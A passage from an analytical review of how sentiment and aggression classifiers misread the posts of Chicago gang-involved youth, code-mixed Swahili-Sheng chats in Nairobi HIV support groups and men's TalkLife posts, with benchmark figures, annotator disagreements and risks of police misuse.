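Chang and colleagues also tested how local the language was by starting their neural network from numerical representations of words built from different collections of tweets. Representations built from the gang network's own tweets gave an F1 of 0.38 for aggression, compared with 0.31 for tweets sent in the same part of Chicago, 0.29 for random numbers and 0.27 for 1.1 million AAE tweets. A classifier that handled AAE perfectly might therefore still misread these writers. Some of the advantage of using the gang network's tweets may come from personal habits, though, because the team shuffled the tweets before splitting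 them, so the same people could appear in training and testing.

### Mourning and lyrics that look like threats

*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes a tweet whose writer denies killing someone's friend or ever knowing him. A stranger would probably take it for a reply to an accusation after a shooting. Young men from Chicago recognised the words as lyrics by the local rapper Lil Durk, and with nothing else to suggest a conflict, the writer was just quoting a song.

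Tweets about grief can also contain swearing. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the writer says a friend died over something stupid, curses several times and adds a devil-face emoji. A support vector machine labelled the tweet as aggression, while the network with context correctly labelled it as loss. In an example from *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the writer curses the state and the drug police and adds a middle finger and a sad face. Annotators who knew that the police had just arrested someone the writer loved labelled the tweet as loss, although they agreed that it also fits the definition of aggression.

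Photos are also easy to misread. *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications* (Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra, 2023) describes a profile that named a gang and showed someone with stacks of money. The captions expressed a longing to see that person again, so the photos may have been of a friend and not the account's owner.

Insider knowledge can also reveal a threat in a tweet that looks innocent. For example, the clapping-hands emoji can mean shooting someone, because "clap" means to shoot. Each of these examples is convincing, but none of the studies counts how many grief posts or lyrics an outsider would mistake for threats.

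### The error analysis of grief posts

In 2018 the project also looked at why the first classifier labelled particular tweets as loss. The strongest feature was "RIP", with a weight of 1.39, followed by "free" (1.07), which people write for friends in jail, and "damn" (1.02). The praying-hands emoji had a slightly lower weight. A tweet that listed dead friends after "RIP" was easy to classify.

The published mistake involves a tweet that seems to warn people to side with the writer's gang or end up on a T-shirt, presumably one printed in memory of the dead. The classifier labelled it as loss because of the gang's initials, an emoji and the word "a". The initials probably counted towards loss because friends also use them in tributes. The team had kept words like "a" because they help identify unfamiliar words as nouns. The analysis covers three tweets in detail, so it explains how such an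 error happens but not how often.

Chang and colleagues also found that the 2018 network missed the grief in a hashtag that joined "free" to a jailed friend's name, because it processed whole words and treated the hashtag as an unknown word.

Zhong and colleagues tested which words the 2018 network relied on for its aggression labels by hiding one word at a time and measuring how much its confidence fell. In at least 10% of those labels, it relied heavily on words like "a" and "on". When the team inserted "on" into 800 tweets where it sounded natural, the network changed its label from not aggressive to aggressive for about 36 of them. The 2016 method did the same for 121. One possible reason is the insult about smoking "on" a dead rival, which would link an ordinary word to aggression in a small training set.

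To correct this, annotators highlighted the words that made each tweet aggressive, and the team trained a new network to give those words more weight. Its F1 for aggression rose only from 0.41 to 0.43, but a highlighted word was the most influential one in 69% of cases, up from 54%, and inserting "on" changed 23 labels instead of 36. The new network is therefore clearly better for people whose tweets contain "on", even though its F1 is about the same.

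### Young people as experts

Frey and colleagues recruited two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs. A violence prevention organisation in Chicago recommended them, and Columbia employed them and gave them tablets. The men didn't think of what they knew as expertise, and at first they left out vital details they assumed everybody knew. The researchers addressed this by having them go through tweets with people who knew nothing about gangs.

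The two men explained 185 tweets. Social work students trained on those explanations, then each labelled about 100 tweets a week, with two students labelling every tweet. When the students disagreed, one of the young men or a senior researcher decided. The young men also had to keep providing new information because the conflicts between gangs kept changing.

Insiders removed aggression labels when they read tweets as lyrics, but insiders don't always find less aggression. For *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019), two other Chicagoans, a man in his early twenties and a female outreach worker in her late twenties, labelled 1,851 tweets that contained images. Two trained students labelled the same tweets.

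| Annotator | Tweets labelled aggression | Tweets labelled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% |
| Community expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Community expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% |

The community experts found several times as much aggression as the students did. Many of the disagreements involved hand gestures. The experts knew that making a gang's sign upwards shows support and making it downwards shows contempt, but the students attached no special importance to gestures, so adding more students would not have revealed the difference.

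Patton and colleagues also suggest that the experts and the students feared different mistakes. A missed threat could lead to the death of someone an expert knew, while the students may have been reluctant to confirm a stereotype. The Chicago result fits the Los Angeles study, where ingroup annotators also found more anger, but it doesn't show how an untrained stranger or a police officer would label the tweets, because the students had weeks of training.

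The method has limits. Two people cannot represent a city, and Frey and colleagues' experts sometimes contradicted each other. The community experts in the image study took about 48 hours to label the whole set and admitted that they had sometimes selected the wrong label by accident. When Zhong and colleagues' annotators reviewed the 329 aggression labels, they disputed 39 (12%). They also found that 55 of the 329 were aggressive only because of something outside the text, so even a perfect text-only classifier would miss them.

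The language also dates quickly. Chang and colleagues retrained the 2016 classifier on the larger corpus but had no new data for its tagger and phrase table, which were already missing vocabulary.

Results may not carry over to another group of friends even within Chicago. Murthy and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people affected by gang violence, using tweets from the circles of two teenagers who had been killed, one of them Barnes. It found 42% of the relevant tweets when the same people appeared in both the training and test data, and 20% when they trained it on one circle and tested it on the other.

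### Aggression in the two days after a loss

The social workers had noticed that threats often followed expressions of grief. Patton, Rambow and colleagues tested this in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (2018), using 2,256 labelled tweets from 235 users. After a tweet expressing loss, the expected number of aggressive tweets was 13% higher the next day (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 23%) and 21% higher on the second day (12% to 30%). They found no effect after the second day.

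These increases are modest, and aggressive tweets are uncommon. If someone posts an aggressive tweet once every ten days on average, a 21% rise takes the expected number for that day from 0.10 to 0.12. Only 25 of the 235 users ever went from a loss tweet to an aggressive one.

A second test in the same study compared consecutive tweets within 24 hours. Loss tended to follow loss and aggression to follow aggression, but an aggressive tweet did not directly follow a loss tweet more often than chance would predict. The two-day pattern also does not show that grief causes aggression, since a shooting could prompt both. The study is not about offline violence, since an aggressive tweet can be an insult or a boast. Stuart, Riley and Pourreza (2020) point out in *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* that no research had established how closely aggressive tweets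 and offline violence are linked.

Even so, the finding gives outreach workers a reason to contact a mourner within a day or two and offer grief counselling, provided the post is labelled correctly. A worker may arrive to defuse a threat that nobody made if a grief post is marked as aggression, or may not hurry if a threat is marked as grief.

Confusing grief with aggression would also distort the research. Mourners often post about a loss for days, and a classifier that labelled some of those later posts aggressive would produce an apparent rise in aggression after the loss even if aggression had not increased. Patton and colleagues avoided this by using human labels, but anyone who repeats the study with automatic labels will have to check for it.

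### Who receives the alerts

The tool could save time for outreach workers, who already searched social media by hand and could not keep up. If the 2018 network with context processed 1,000 tweets in the same proportions as its test data, about 67 would be aggressive. The network would flag about 31 of those, along with about 50 that aren't aggressive. A worker would then read about 81 tweets instead of 1,000 and could ignore the mistakes, but would miss the other 36 aggressive tweets.

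If police used these results for a watch list, the same 50 mistakes would count against people who had threatened no one. Frey and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which about 95% of police agencies used social media in some way, and report that New York's police monitored children as young as 10. According to Stuart and colleagues, misreadings by police and other outsiders have already led to closer surveillance and wrongful convictions. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues connect misread gestures on Facebook with the arrest of more than 100 young Black men in New York, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime.

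The project decided to share its data and methods with community organisations but not with the police, partly because young people would stop talking to outreach workers if the conversation could end in an arrest. It also reworded the tweets it published so that nobody could search for them.

These precautions are sensible, but they are better at preventing misuse of the project's own copy than at stopping someone else from building a similar system. The 2018 classifier's code and the first 820 tweets are public, and a police department could hire its own annotators. Chang and colleagues also let the outreach organisations decide when to involve the police. In *Meet Them Where They Are*, Patton, Mathiyazhagan and Landau (2021) note that police forces and school districts were already using AI to look for harmful posts, and warn that misread posts could put young people on a path to jail.

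Other designs carry less risk. Stuart and colleagues counted grief tweets for 18 gang territories instead of for individuals, which is enough for a counselling service to know where to go. They also found in their fieldwork that grief returns on birthdays and on the anniversary of a death, when an outsider would see no reason for it. New York's E-Responder programme, which *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and mHealth* (2020) describes, trains people to recognise dangerous posts and calm the dispute online. This is slower than using a classifier, but the person who reads the post also has to deal with its writer. Microsoft's *Just Tech* describes how Patton has also used virtual reality to teach young people and policymakers how others can use posts against them.

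### The project since 2024

It is unclear whether this line of work has continued since 2024. The latest known study to reuse the tweets, by Murthy and colleagues, appeared in April 2023. It changed the goal from finding gang members to finding people affected by gang violence, so that a label would not imply a crime. But the words that most influenced one of the study's classifiers were also the most common words in a collection of AAE tweets. That classifier may partly have been detecting the dialect, in which case it would direct counsellors, or anyone else with access, to Black users in general.

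It is also unclear whether anyone has run a current language model on the 820 public tweets. Such a model should easily avoid some of the old errors. It splits unfamiliar words into pieces, which may help it interpret a hashtag that joins "free" to a name, and its training data probably included many rap lyrics. But it cannot determine from a tweet alone that a name belongs to someone who died on the next block last week.

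## Mixed Swahili, English and Sheng in Nairobi youth chat groups

Young people in Nairobi often switch languages partway through a message, which linguists call code-mixing. The Chicago tweets were in English, but these messages mix English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang that blends the other two with local languages and keeps changing. Githiora (2002), in *Sheng*, describes it as a widespread mixed code, based on Swahili and used mainly by the young.

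### The chat groups

The evidence comes from private WhatsApp chats, not public posts. *Facilitated WhatsApp Support Groups for Youth Living With HIV in Nairobi, Kenya* (Ronen, Mugo and colleagues, 2023) describes two support groups set up in 2019 for 55 people aged 14 to 24, one for those under 18 and one for the rest. A trained adult sent each group a weekly message on a topic such as stigma or side effects, answered questions and encouraged discussion. Over six months, half of the members sent 28 messages or fewer and about a quarter sent none, so a few members wrote much of the text.

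In *A Linguistic Annotation Framework to Study Interactions in Multilingual Healthcare Conversational Forums* (2021), Mondal, Bali and colleagues had two Kenyan annotators label the language of every word in the 6,556 messages. About a quarter of the messages mixed languages, sometimes within a single word. "Tutawash", for example, joins the Swahili "tuta-" ("we will") to the English "wash".

Mondal, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Language Patterns and Behaviour of the Peer Supporters*, found that group members used English mostly for information, especially medical information, and Swahili and Sheng more for greetings and chat. A classifier that works best on English is therefore least accurate on casual messages such as jokes.

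Among messages of three words or more, human annotators labelled 11% of the Swahili-only ones negative (32 of 302) but only 2% of the English-only ones (24 of 1,381). A classifier that labels Swahili it can't interpret as neutral would therefore miss many of the unhappy messages and make the group look happier than it was. This is a salience error, whereas the earlier cases involved false negativity.

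Training data is scarce. *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024) describes a collection of more than 29,000 Kenyan tweets in English, Swahili and Sheng about ride-hailing, of which only 553 are labeled for training and 2,000 for testing.

In 2022, Mondal and colleagues trained two multilingual transformers to find negative messages in the chats so that the facilitator could respond to them. The better one, XLM-R, found 42% of the negative messages, but only 14% of the messages it flagged were negative.

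Translating the chats into English raised the F1 score for negative messages only from 0.21 to 0.26, while the same approach scored 0.74 on English film reviews. The researchers attributed 29% of the errors they examined to language. Another 14% came from questions, which the model tended to label negative, such as "Maybe share with us, why did you fear them??" The annotators had not labelled that message negative.

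### Feeling in plain words

*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) gives "sawa tu" as an example of understatement. "Sawa" means "okay" and "tu" means "just". The phrase can mean that the writer is content, or fed up and no longer arguing, depending on the tone and the emoji that follows.

Suppose the facilitator moves a meeting to a day when one member has to work, and that member replies "sawa tu". A classifier that translates the message first gets "just okay". VADER's word list gives "okay" a score of 0.9, so the formula from the emoji example returns 0.9 / √(0.81 + 15) ≈ 0.23, and the program labels a resigned message positive. A transformer would more likely label it neutral. Neither program can do much better without knowing that the member has to work that day.

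Another example is "Kama hauko shule shindaapo", which means "If you're not in school, stay there". People use it to tell someone without schooling to keep out of the discussion, though it sounds like practical advice. In *Beyond Metrics*, Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models this message and thousands of others from the same chats, and asked each model for a label and an explanation.

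| Models | Label | Translation or reading given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo | Neutral | Correct, but read as ordinary advice |
| Mistral-7B | Neutral | "If school had not closed" |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Neutral | "If you hadn't gone to school, you would have passed" |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Negative | Unhappiness about not being in school |
| Llama-2-70B | Negative | School is closed |
| Gemma-7B | Negative | "You are not going to school today" |

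The reference label is negative, so the three models that misread the sentence are scored as correct, and the two that translated it correctly are scored as wrong.

Religious phrases and emojis cause similar problems. "He is faithful all the time" declares that God is faithful and is common in Christian call-and-response, but out of context it could be praise for a boyfriend. One member wrote about how hard it was to "take drugs", which in this group almost certainly means HIV medicine, and added "i just take heart", an expression of resilience. Another member used an emoji in place of a word to ask whether drinking alcohol is bad, so a program that deletes emojis receives only "Is bad?".

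### Two sets of labels for the same chats

Two groups of Kenyan annotators have labelled these chats, with very different results. The 2021 annotators counted a message as positive only if it expressed a strongly positive opinion, and they could see up to ten earlier messages. For the 2025 study, two Kenyans aged 20 to 24, fluent in all three languages, labelled 6,197 messages. They counted messages expressing joy, support, pride or optimism as positive and judged each message on its own.

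Ochieng and colleagues' 2024 test used the older labels, under which 80 of 3,719 messages (2%) were positive. Under the new labels, 1,196 of the 6,121 messages on which both annotators agreed (20%) were positive. Part of the increase comes from short messages such as "Hahaha", because the 2024 test excluded messages under three words. The rest probably comes mainly from the broader definition of positive. A classifier that matched one set of labels perfectly would score poorly against the other.

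The older labels also treated some teasing as hostility. In the younger group, 74% of the negative messages belonged to a category that Mondal and colleagues define as ranting, bantering or expressing anger at the person addressed. If friendly banter has a negative reference label, a classifier that mistakes it for anger is counted as correct. The published figures don't separate banter from anger, so the size of this problem is unknown.

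### Results on the agreed messages

The 2025 study tested seven language models, none of them current. Each received definitions of the three labels and a few worked examples, and had to return a label, an explanation and a confidence score. The table gives the results for the 6,121 agreed messages and for a second test on messages rewritten to reverse the feeling.

| Model | Average F1, agreed messages | F1 for negative, agreed messages | Share of reversed messages answered | F1 on the reversed messages it answered |
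|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.88 | 0.92 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 99.5% | 0.79 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 47.4% | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 37.6% | 0.93 |

An average near 0.90 is a big improvement on 2022, though the new labels may be easier to match. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, did as well as GPT-4-32k.

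LLaMA-3-8B's F1 score of 0.51 on negative messages is the exception, and Ochieng and colleagues interpret it as difficulty with implicit or culturally specific negativity. The F1 score alone can't establish that, because different kinds of error can produce the same score. A model would score 0.51 if it found only 34% of the 351 negative messages and raised no false alarms, or if it found 70% of them and also labelled 8% of the 4,574 neutral messages negative. LLaMA's score rose to 0.77 when the test contained only positive and negative messages, which suggests that false alarms on neutral messages were a large part of the problem.

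The class scores are only a rough guide, however, because they cannot all be ordinary F1 scores for the same 6,121 messages. GPT-4-Turbo labelled every message and scored 0.98 on positive messages and 0.92 on negative ones. Those scores allow so few mistakes that its neutral score should be about 0.99, but the published figure is 0.75. If the neutral messages were scored separately, 0.75 would mean that the model often labelled them as positive or negative, which would match what Chen and colleagues found in tweets and Reddit comments.

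The results for positive messages go against the pattern in the Los Angeles study. On the original positive and negative messages, all seven models scored 0.97 or more for positive. At that level, a model can have mislabelled at most about 7% of the positive messages it answered, so even the small models can't have labelled many of them negative, despite the slang, code-mixing and little-studied language. But the test's positive messages are only those that both annotators found positive, including a lot of plain laughter. It excludes the teasing they disagreed about.

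### Messages with the feeling reversed

A model can score well by detecting "haha" or "thank you" and ignoring the rest of a message. To check for this, Ochieng and colleagues had GPT-4 reverse the sentiment of each of the 1,547 agreed messages that were positive or negative, changing as little else as possible. For example, "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") became "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea"). A model that classifies by meaning should change its label.

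The researchers multiplied each model's F1 score by the share of messages it answered. Gemma's adjusted score fell from 0.94 on the original messages to 0.47 on the reversed ones, Mistral's from 0.89 to 0.47, OpenChat's from 0.91 to 0.44 and LLaMA's from 0.78 to 0.35. The scores of both GPT-4 versions rose slightly, to 0.98.

Those drops come almost entirely from missing answers rather than from a failure to understand the reversal. Gemma returned no valid label for more than half of the reversed messages, and on the rest it did as well as GPT-4 (0.98 × 0.476 ≈ 0.47). The models may have skipped the harder messages, so their scores on the ones they answered could overstate their ability.

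Ochieng and colleagues conclude that subtle changes in tone, emoji or phrasing disrupted these models. A technical fault seems at least as likely. Gemma and Mistral come from different companies, yet both answered exactly 47.6% of the messages, and OpenChat answered 47.4%. All three had answered at least 96% of the originals, and confusion is unlikely to have affected them so equally. An interrupted run or a formatting problem could produce such similar rates. Missing answers are easier to handle than wrong ones, because a user can see them and run the message again.

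Phi-4 is the only model whose score fell because of wrong labels rather than missing answers. It answered nearly everything, but its F1 was 0.67 on messages rewritten as positive and 0.90 on those rewritten as negative. If it never answered "neutral", these scores imply that it labelled roughly 110 of the 351 positive rewrites (about 30%) as negative. That would be a serious rate of valence errors, but the assumption is strong because the prompt allowed "neutral".

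### GPT-4 as writer, selector and judge

The success of the two GPT-4 versions on this test would be stronger evidence if GPT-4 had not helped to create the test. GPT-4 rewrote each message three ways, selected the rewrite that best reversed the feeling, and helped to judge the quality of the result. It is likely to classify a text as negative if it wrote and selected that text to be clearly negative.

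Six people checked a sample of 50 rewritten messages. The table shows the share that passed each criterion.

| Criterion | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Natural | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Feeling clearly reversed | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Meaning otherwise kept | 0.78 | 0.58 |

People found about a third of the messages unnatural. The 0.79 score matters more for the results because it means that about a fifth of the messages did not clearly reverse the feeling. The GPT-4 models still matched the intended label almost every time, so their 0.98 score partly reflects agreement with what GPT-4 intended rather than with how a Kenyan reader would interpret the messages.

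GPT-4 rewrote "but kulinice" ("but it was nice") as "but kulinice was disappointing", leaving the English "nice" inside the mixed Swahili-English word. In another message, a member thanked someone for a clear explanation. In the negative version, the member accuses that person of dodging the questions and uses the phrase "I hate", which the researchers consider rare in this kind of feedback. Rewrites from positive to negative were the worse kind and make up 77% of the set.

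GPT-4 also tended to translate Sheng and shorthand into English or standard Swahili. A half-English, half-Swahili message about coughing until the chest hurts became an all-English message about feeling much better. The reversed messages therefore contain less code-mixing than the originals, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model understands Sheng.

Human ratings of such sentences can also depend on who the raters are. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) measured how well people agreed about generated sentences that mixed languages. Agreement on their overall verdicts was 0.63 for German and 0.42 for French, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different six people might have given the Nairobi messages a noticeably higher or lower naturalness score.

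A better test would have young Nairobi residents write the reversals themselves. This would need funding, but 200 good messages would be more useful than 1,547 doubtful ones.

### Explanations as a check

Asking a model to explain its label can show that it chose the right one without understanding the message. In 2024 all seven models correctly labelled "Hi guys meeting yetu imekuewaje" ("how was the meeting") as neutral, but only the two GPT-4 versions understood the question. The others took it for a simple greeting or an announcement.

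Classifiers are often right by luck when most messages have the same label. Under the 2024 labels, 94% of the messages were neutral, so a program that labelled everything neutral would have scored about 0.91 on the researchers' weighted F1 measure. Mistral-7B had the highest F1 in that test, although it often mistranslated Swahili.

In the 2025 study, two annotators rated 480 explanations on four yes-or-no criteria, including faithfulness (whether the explanation reflects the message without inventing anything). On the agreed messages, GPT-4-32k scored 1.00 for faithfulness, Phi-4 0.92, LLaMA-3-8B 0.68 and Mistral-7B 0.62. Mistral and GPT-4-32k had tied on average F1, which measures only the labels.

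A mistranslation in a model's explanation shows that the model didn't follow the sentence. A plausible explanation is weaker evidence that it did, because a model can produce one that had nothing to do with its choice of label. A wrong explanation with a right label may not matter to someone who only needs a chart of the group's mood. It matters more to a facilitator who reads the explanation to decide what to reply.

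The models' confidence scores were of little use for spotting errors. LLaMA-3-8B rated its confidence at 4.3 out of 5 on average for the agreed messages, slightly above both GPT-4 versions, although its labels were the worst.

### Comparison with South African tweets

*Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, a South African study, helps show whether a lack of training data in a language is enough to cause errors. It compared five older models' labels with human ones on about 16,800 tweets in English, Sepedi and Setswana about public services such as health, policing and transport.

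| Model | English errors | Sepedi errors | Setswana errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.6% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| PaLM 2 | 9.5% | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| LLaMa 2 | 11.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Dolly 2 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 12.3% | 10.0% |

The only result worse than English was LLaMa 2's on Setswana, and the difference was slight. Evidently, a language with few resources doesn't have to produce more errors when the subject is known and people are stating opinions about it. The prompts named the topic of the tweets, and understanding a complaint about a clinic takes less private knowledge than understanding "sawa tu". This fits the 2022 Nairobi result, where translation into English helped little. However, the South African writers were not specifically young, and the comparison doesn't cover mixing languages within a message.

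A majority vote of the five models reduced the error rate to 0.5%, which is surprisingly low. Even if five models each made independent mistakes on 10% of tweets, three or more would be wrong on about 0.9% of them. Models usually misclassify many of the same hard texts, so it would be unwise to expect this gain elsewhere. Voting also can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as reading "shindaapo" as advice or a remark about closed schools.

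### When two insiders disagree

The two Nairobi annotators disagreed about 76 messages. Both knew the languages and the culture, so an outsider's ignorance can't explain it.

| Message | One annotator | The other annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A tease in Swahili and Sheng with laughing emojis | Negative: ridicule and embarrassment | Positive: criticism made with amusement |
| "Nmeacha izea" ("I'm sorry, I have stopped") | Neutral: a casual apology | Positive: remorse |
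| "U can't see the future but God can" | Neutral: a remark | Positive: trust and reassurance |
| "Hello, guys yani mko tu na mmenyamaza??" ("you are online and you are quiet?") | Negative: disappointment | Neutral: curiosity |

More context could settle some of these disagreements. The annotators judged each message alone, and the messages before "you are quiet?" might show whether the writer was annoyed. With the tease, the writer may have been amused while the target was embarrassed, and a single label can record only one of these feelings. The annotators agree on what the remark about God means but differ on whether reassurance counts as a feeling, which depends on how "positive" is defined.

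Only 1.2% of the messages ended up disputed, but young Kenyans would disagree more often than that. The annotators met regularly to discuss edge cases, which probably removed some disputes. Two people can also agree by chance. If a third of young people in Nairobi would find a certain kind of message hostile and the rest would find it friendly, two annotators picked at random would agree about it 56% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). If all 76 disputed messages were of this kind, about 95 of the agreed messages would be too.

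It makes little sense to count either label as an error on the tease. A classifier should instead match the split among readers, giving positive and negative about 50% each if readers divide evenly. The usual training penalty is already lowest at that split when both labels stay in the training data. A classifier that gives 50% to each has an average penalty of −ln(0.5), about 0.69, while one that gives 90% to negative has an average of (0.11 + 2.30) / 2, about 1.20. Keeping only one annotator's label trains the classifier to be confident about messages on which people disagree. Two annotators are too few to estimate a split, so the disputed messages would need perhaps ten readers each.

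What the classifier should report therefore depends on who uses it. A mood chart can count the tease as half positive and half negative. A facilitator needs to see the message, the ones before it, and a note that readers disagree about it. When context is missing, as with "you are quiet?", the classifier should report "unclear from this message alone", but none of the three labels in the Nairobi test allowed that answer.

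## Classifiers compared with what writers and young readers say

The two annotators in Nairobi guessed what each writer felt, and nobody asked the writers. Smirnov and colleagues avoided that problem by using posts whose writers had named their own mood. One smaller study collected teenagers' ratings of their own feelings, and another asked young readers which messages they found hurtful.

### Mood tags on TalkLife

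TalkLife requires users to choose a mood tag for every new post. Kushner and Sharma (2020), in *Bursts of Activity*, count 59 moods on the list, from "ecstatic" and "amused" to "numb" and "meh".

Smirnov and colleagues licensed 6.6 million posts from 2011 to 2019. They kept posts by people who gave their gender as male or female and picked one of 16 tags with a clear meaning. Five tags count as positive (happy, excited, loving, caring and supportive) and eleven as negative, including lonely, furious and worried. After they dropped very short and very long posts, 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people remained.

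The team pre-registered its analysis, meaning it published the plan before running the analysis. Pre-registration stops researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the striking ones. The team made two opposite predictions. Classifiers might do worse on women's posts because women appear less often in training data, or worse on men's posts because psychologists have found that women express feelings more openly and that men have more trouble putting feelings into words.

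The plan covered three word lists, including VADER, and six transformers. For each of these nine tools, the researchers compared valence errors on men's and women's posts at three levels of detail.

| Level of detail | Comparisons | Error rate significantly higher for men | Significantly higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| 16 mood tags | 144 | 115 | 0 |

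The gap was even wider for salience errors, though only some of the tools can label a post "neutral". Nine downloadable language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. The published plan did not include these models, so the team calls their results exploratory.

Nine of the 18 comparisons in the top row concern positive posts, and in these all nine tools labelled men's happy, excited or loving posts negative more often than women's. This is close to direct evidence of false negativity, because the writers themselves called the posts positive and the sample is very large. But the test compared men with women and did not cover slang or dialect.

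The significance tests are weaker evidence than they seem. With this many posts, even a tiny difference passes a strict threshold. The tests also assume the posts are independent, although the average person wrote about 12 of them. The 18 results all come from the same posts, so they are not 18 separate confirmations. The consistency of the results is more persuasive, since tools as different as a word list and a transformer all erred in the same direction.

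The size of the gap is harder to judge. The main chart shows the percentage by which men's error rate exceeds women's, so 20% could mean error rates of 6% for men and 5% for women, or 60% and 50%. Men and women may also have written about different things under the same tag.

### Do human readers make the same mistake?

Classifiers learn from labels that people assign, so Smirnov and colleagues checked whether people also misjudge men more often. They used 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written to illustrate a particular emotion. In one, the writer felt disgust on reading that hunters had killed a famous lion. The dataset's creators had removed the emotion word and had asked five readers to choose it from a list of seven emotions.

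Readers chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of men's descriptions and 23.6% of women's. Taking the majority answer for each description lowered the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%.

The result is suggestive but weaker than the TalkLife one. Majority answers are the fairer test because five readers' answers about the same sentence are not independent. On that test the gap is only just significant (P = 0.047) and would not have met the threshold of 0.001 that the team set for its main analysis. Six of the seven emotions are also unpleasant, so a reader could choose the wrong one, such as "guilt" for "shame", without mistaking a good feeling for a bad one.

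Smirnov and colleagues suggest that annotators may be worse at recognising men's feelings, and that classifiers trained on their labels then have the same problem. This can't fully explain the gap, because word lists don't learn from labelled posts and their valence errors were also higher for men. Men may give fewer clues to their feelings in what they write, which would make their posts harder for both people and software to interpret.

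### How an error gap becomes a false difference in mood

Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how far such a gap could mislead someone who compares two groups. Suppose the same share *f* of posts by women and by men express sadness. A classifier misses a share *e* of the women's sad posts and a slightly larger share, *e* + Δ, of the men's. It then reports these shares of sad posts:

- women: *f* × (1 − *e*)
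- men: *f* × (1 − (*e* + Δ))

Researchers usually report the relative difference, which is the larger share divided by the smaller one, minus 1. The true share *f* cancels out, and what remains is the **bias attribution factor**:

(1 − *e*) / (1 − (*e* + Δ)) − 1

With *e* = 0.30 and Δ = 0.07, the factor is 0.70 / 0.63 − 1, or about 0.11. If 20% of the posts in each group are sad, the classifier labels 14% of women's posts and 12.6% of men's posts as sad, so the women's rate looks about 11% higher even though the true rates are equal.

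The same seven-point gap distorts the comparison between women and men more when the classifier misses more posts overall. If it misses 60% of women's sad posts and 67% of men's, the measured ratio of women's to men's sad posts is 21% too high (0.40 / 0.33 − 1).

In the TalkLife data, the factor was above 10% in 48% of model and mood tag combinations and reached a maximum of about 50%. Its average across models varied a lot between tags.

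| Mood tag | Average bias attribution factor |
|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% |
| Furious | 16.6% |
| Lonely | 15.5% |
| Happy | 9.7% |
| Sad | 8.6% |
| Angry | 5.3% |
| Annoyed | 3.8% |

Smirnov and colleagues warn that changes in who is posting could explain some of the mood swings that researchers report, but this holds only for small swings. The factor compares an all-female group with an all-male one, so a partial shift in the mix has a smaller effect. If the share of women among the posters falls from 60% to 40%, the classifier in the first example detects 65.8% of the sad posts instead of 67.2%, and sadness appears to fall by only 2%. A shift like this is far too small to explain the 40% rise in sadness after Kobe Bryant's death.

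The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the classifier wrongly labels 5% of the posts that aren't sad as sad in both groups, the measured rates are 18% for women and 16.6% for men, and the apparent gap shrinks from 11% to 8%. When false alarms differ between groups, as they did for anger in the Los Angeles tweets, they can widen or reverse the gap.

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can work out the true rate from the measured one. For the men, dividing the measured 12.6% by 0.63 gives the true 20%. But this works only if the error rates come from similar people on the same platform, and few projects have the writers' own labels needed to measure them.

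### Does a mood tag describe the post?

As noted earlier, one problem with mood tags is that the writer's mood may not show in the words. This is clearly true of some TalkLife posts. The writer of one, which Kushner and Sharma paraphrase as "The leaves are crunchy today", still had to choose a mood.

Much of what people post on TalkLife is probably everyday chat. For *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021), researchers trained a BERT classifier to find posts about mental health, and it selected about 1.5 million of 10.9 million. That share is rough, because the classifier was right only about 85% of the time.

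Valence errors are harder to blame on the tag, because the text has to sound like the opposite of what the writer felt. But one of the everyday posts in that project was "Happy mother's day", which someone whose mother has died might tag "sad". If a classifier labels that post "positive", the label fits the words but still counts as a valence error.

One way to test the objection is to ask writers about the post instead of their mood. Li, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025). In the study, 123 social media users in the United States uploaded 729 of their own posts and marked every emotion each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.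 The table compares each group's majority labels with the writers' own.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

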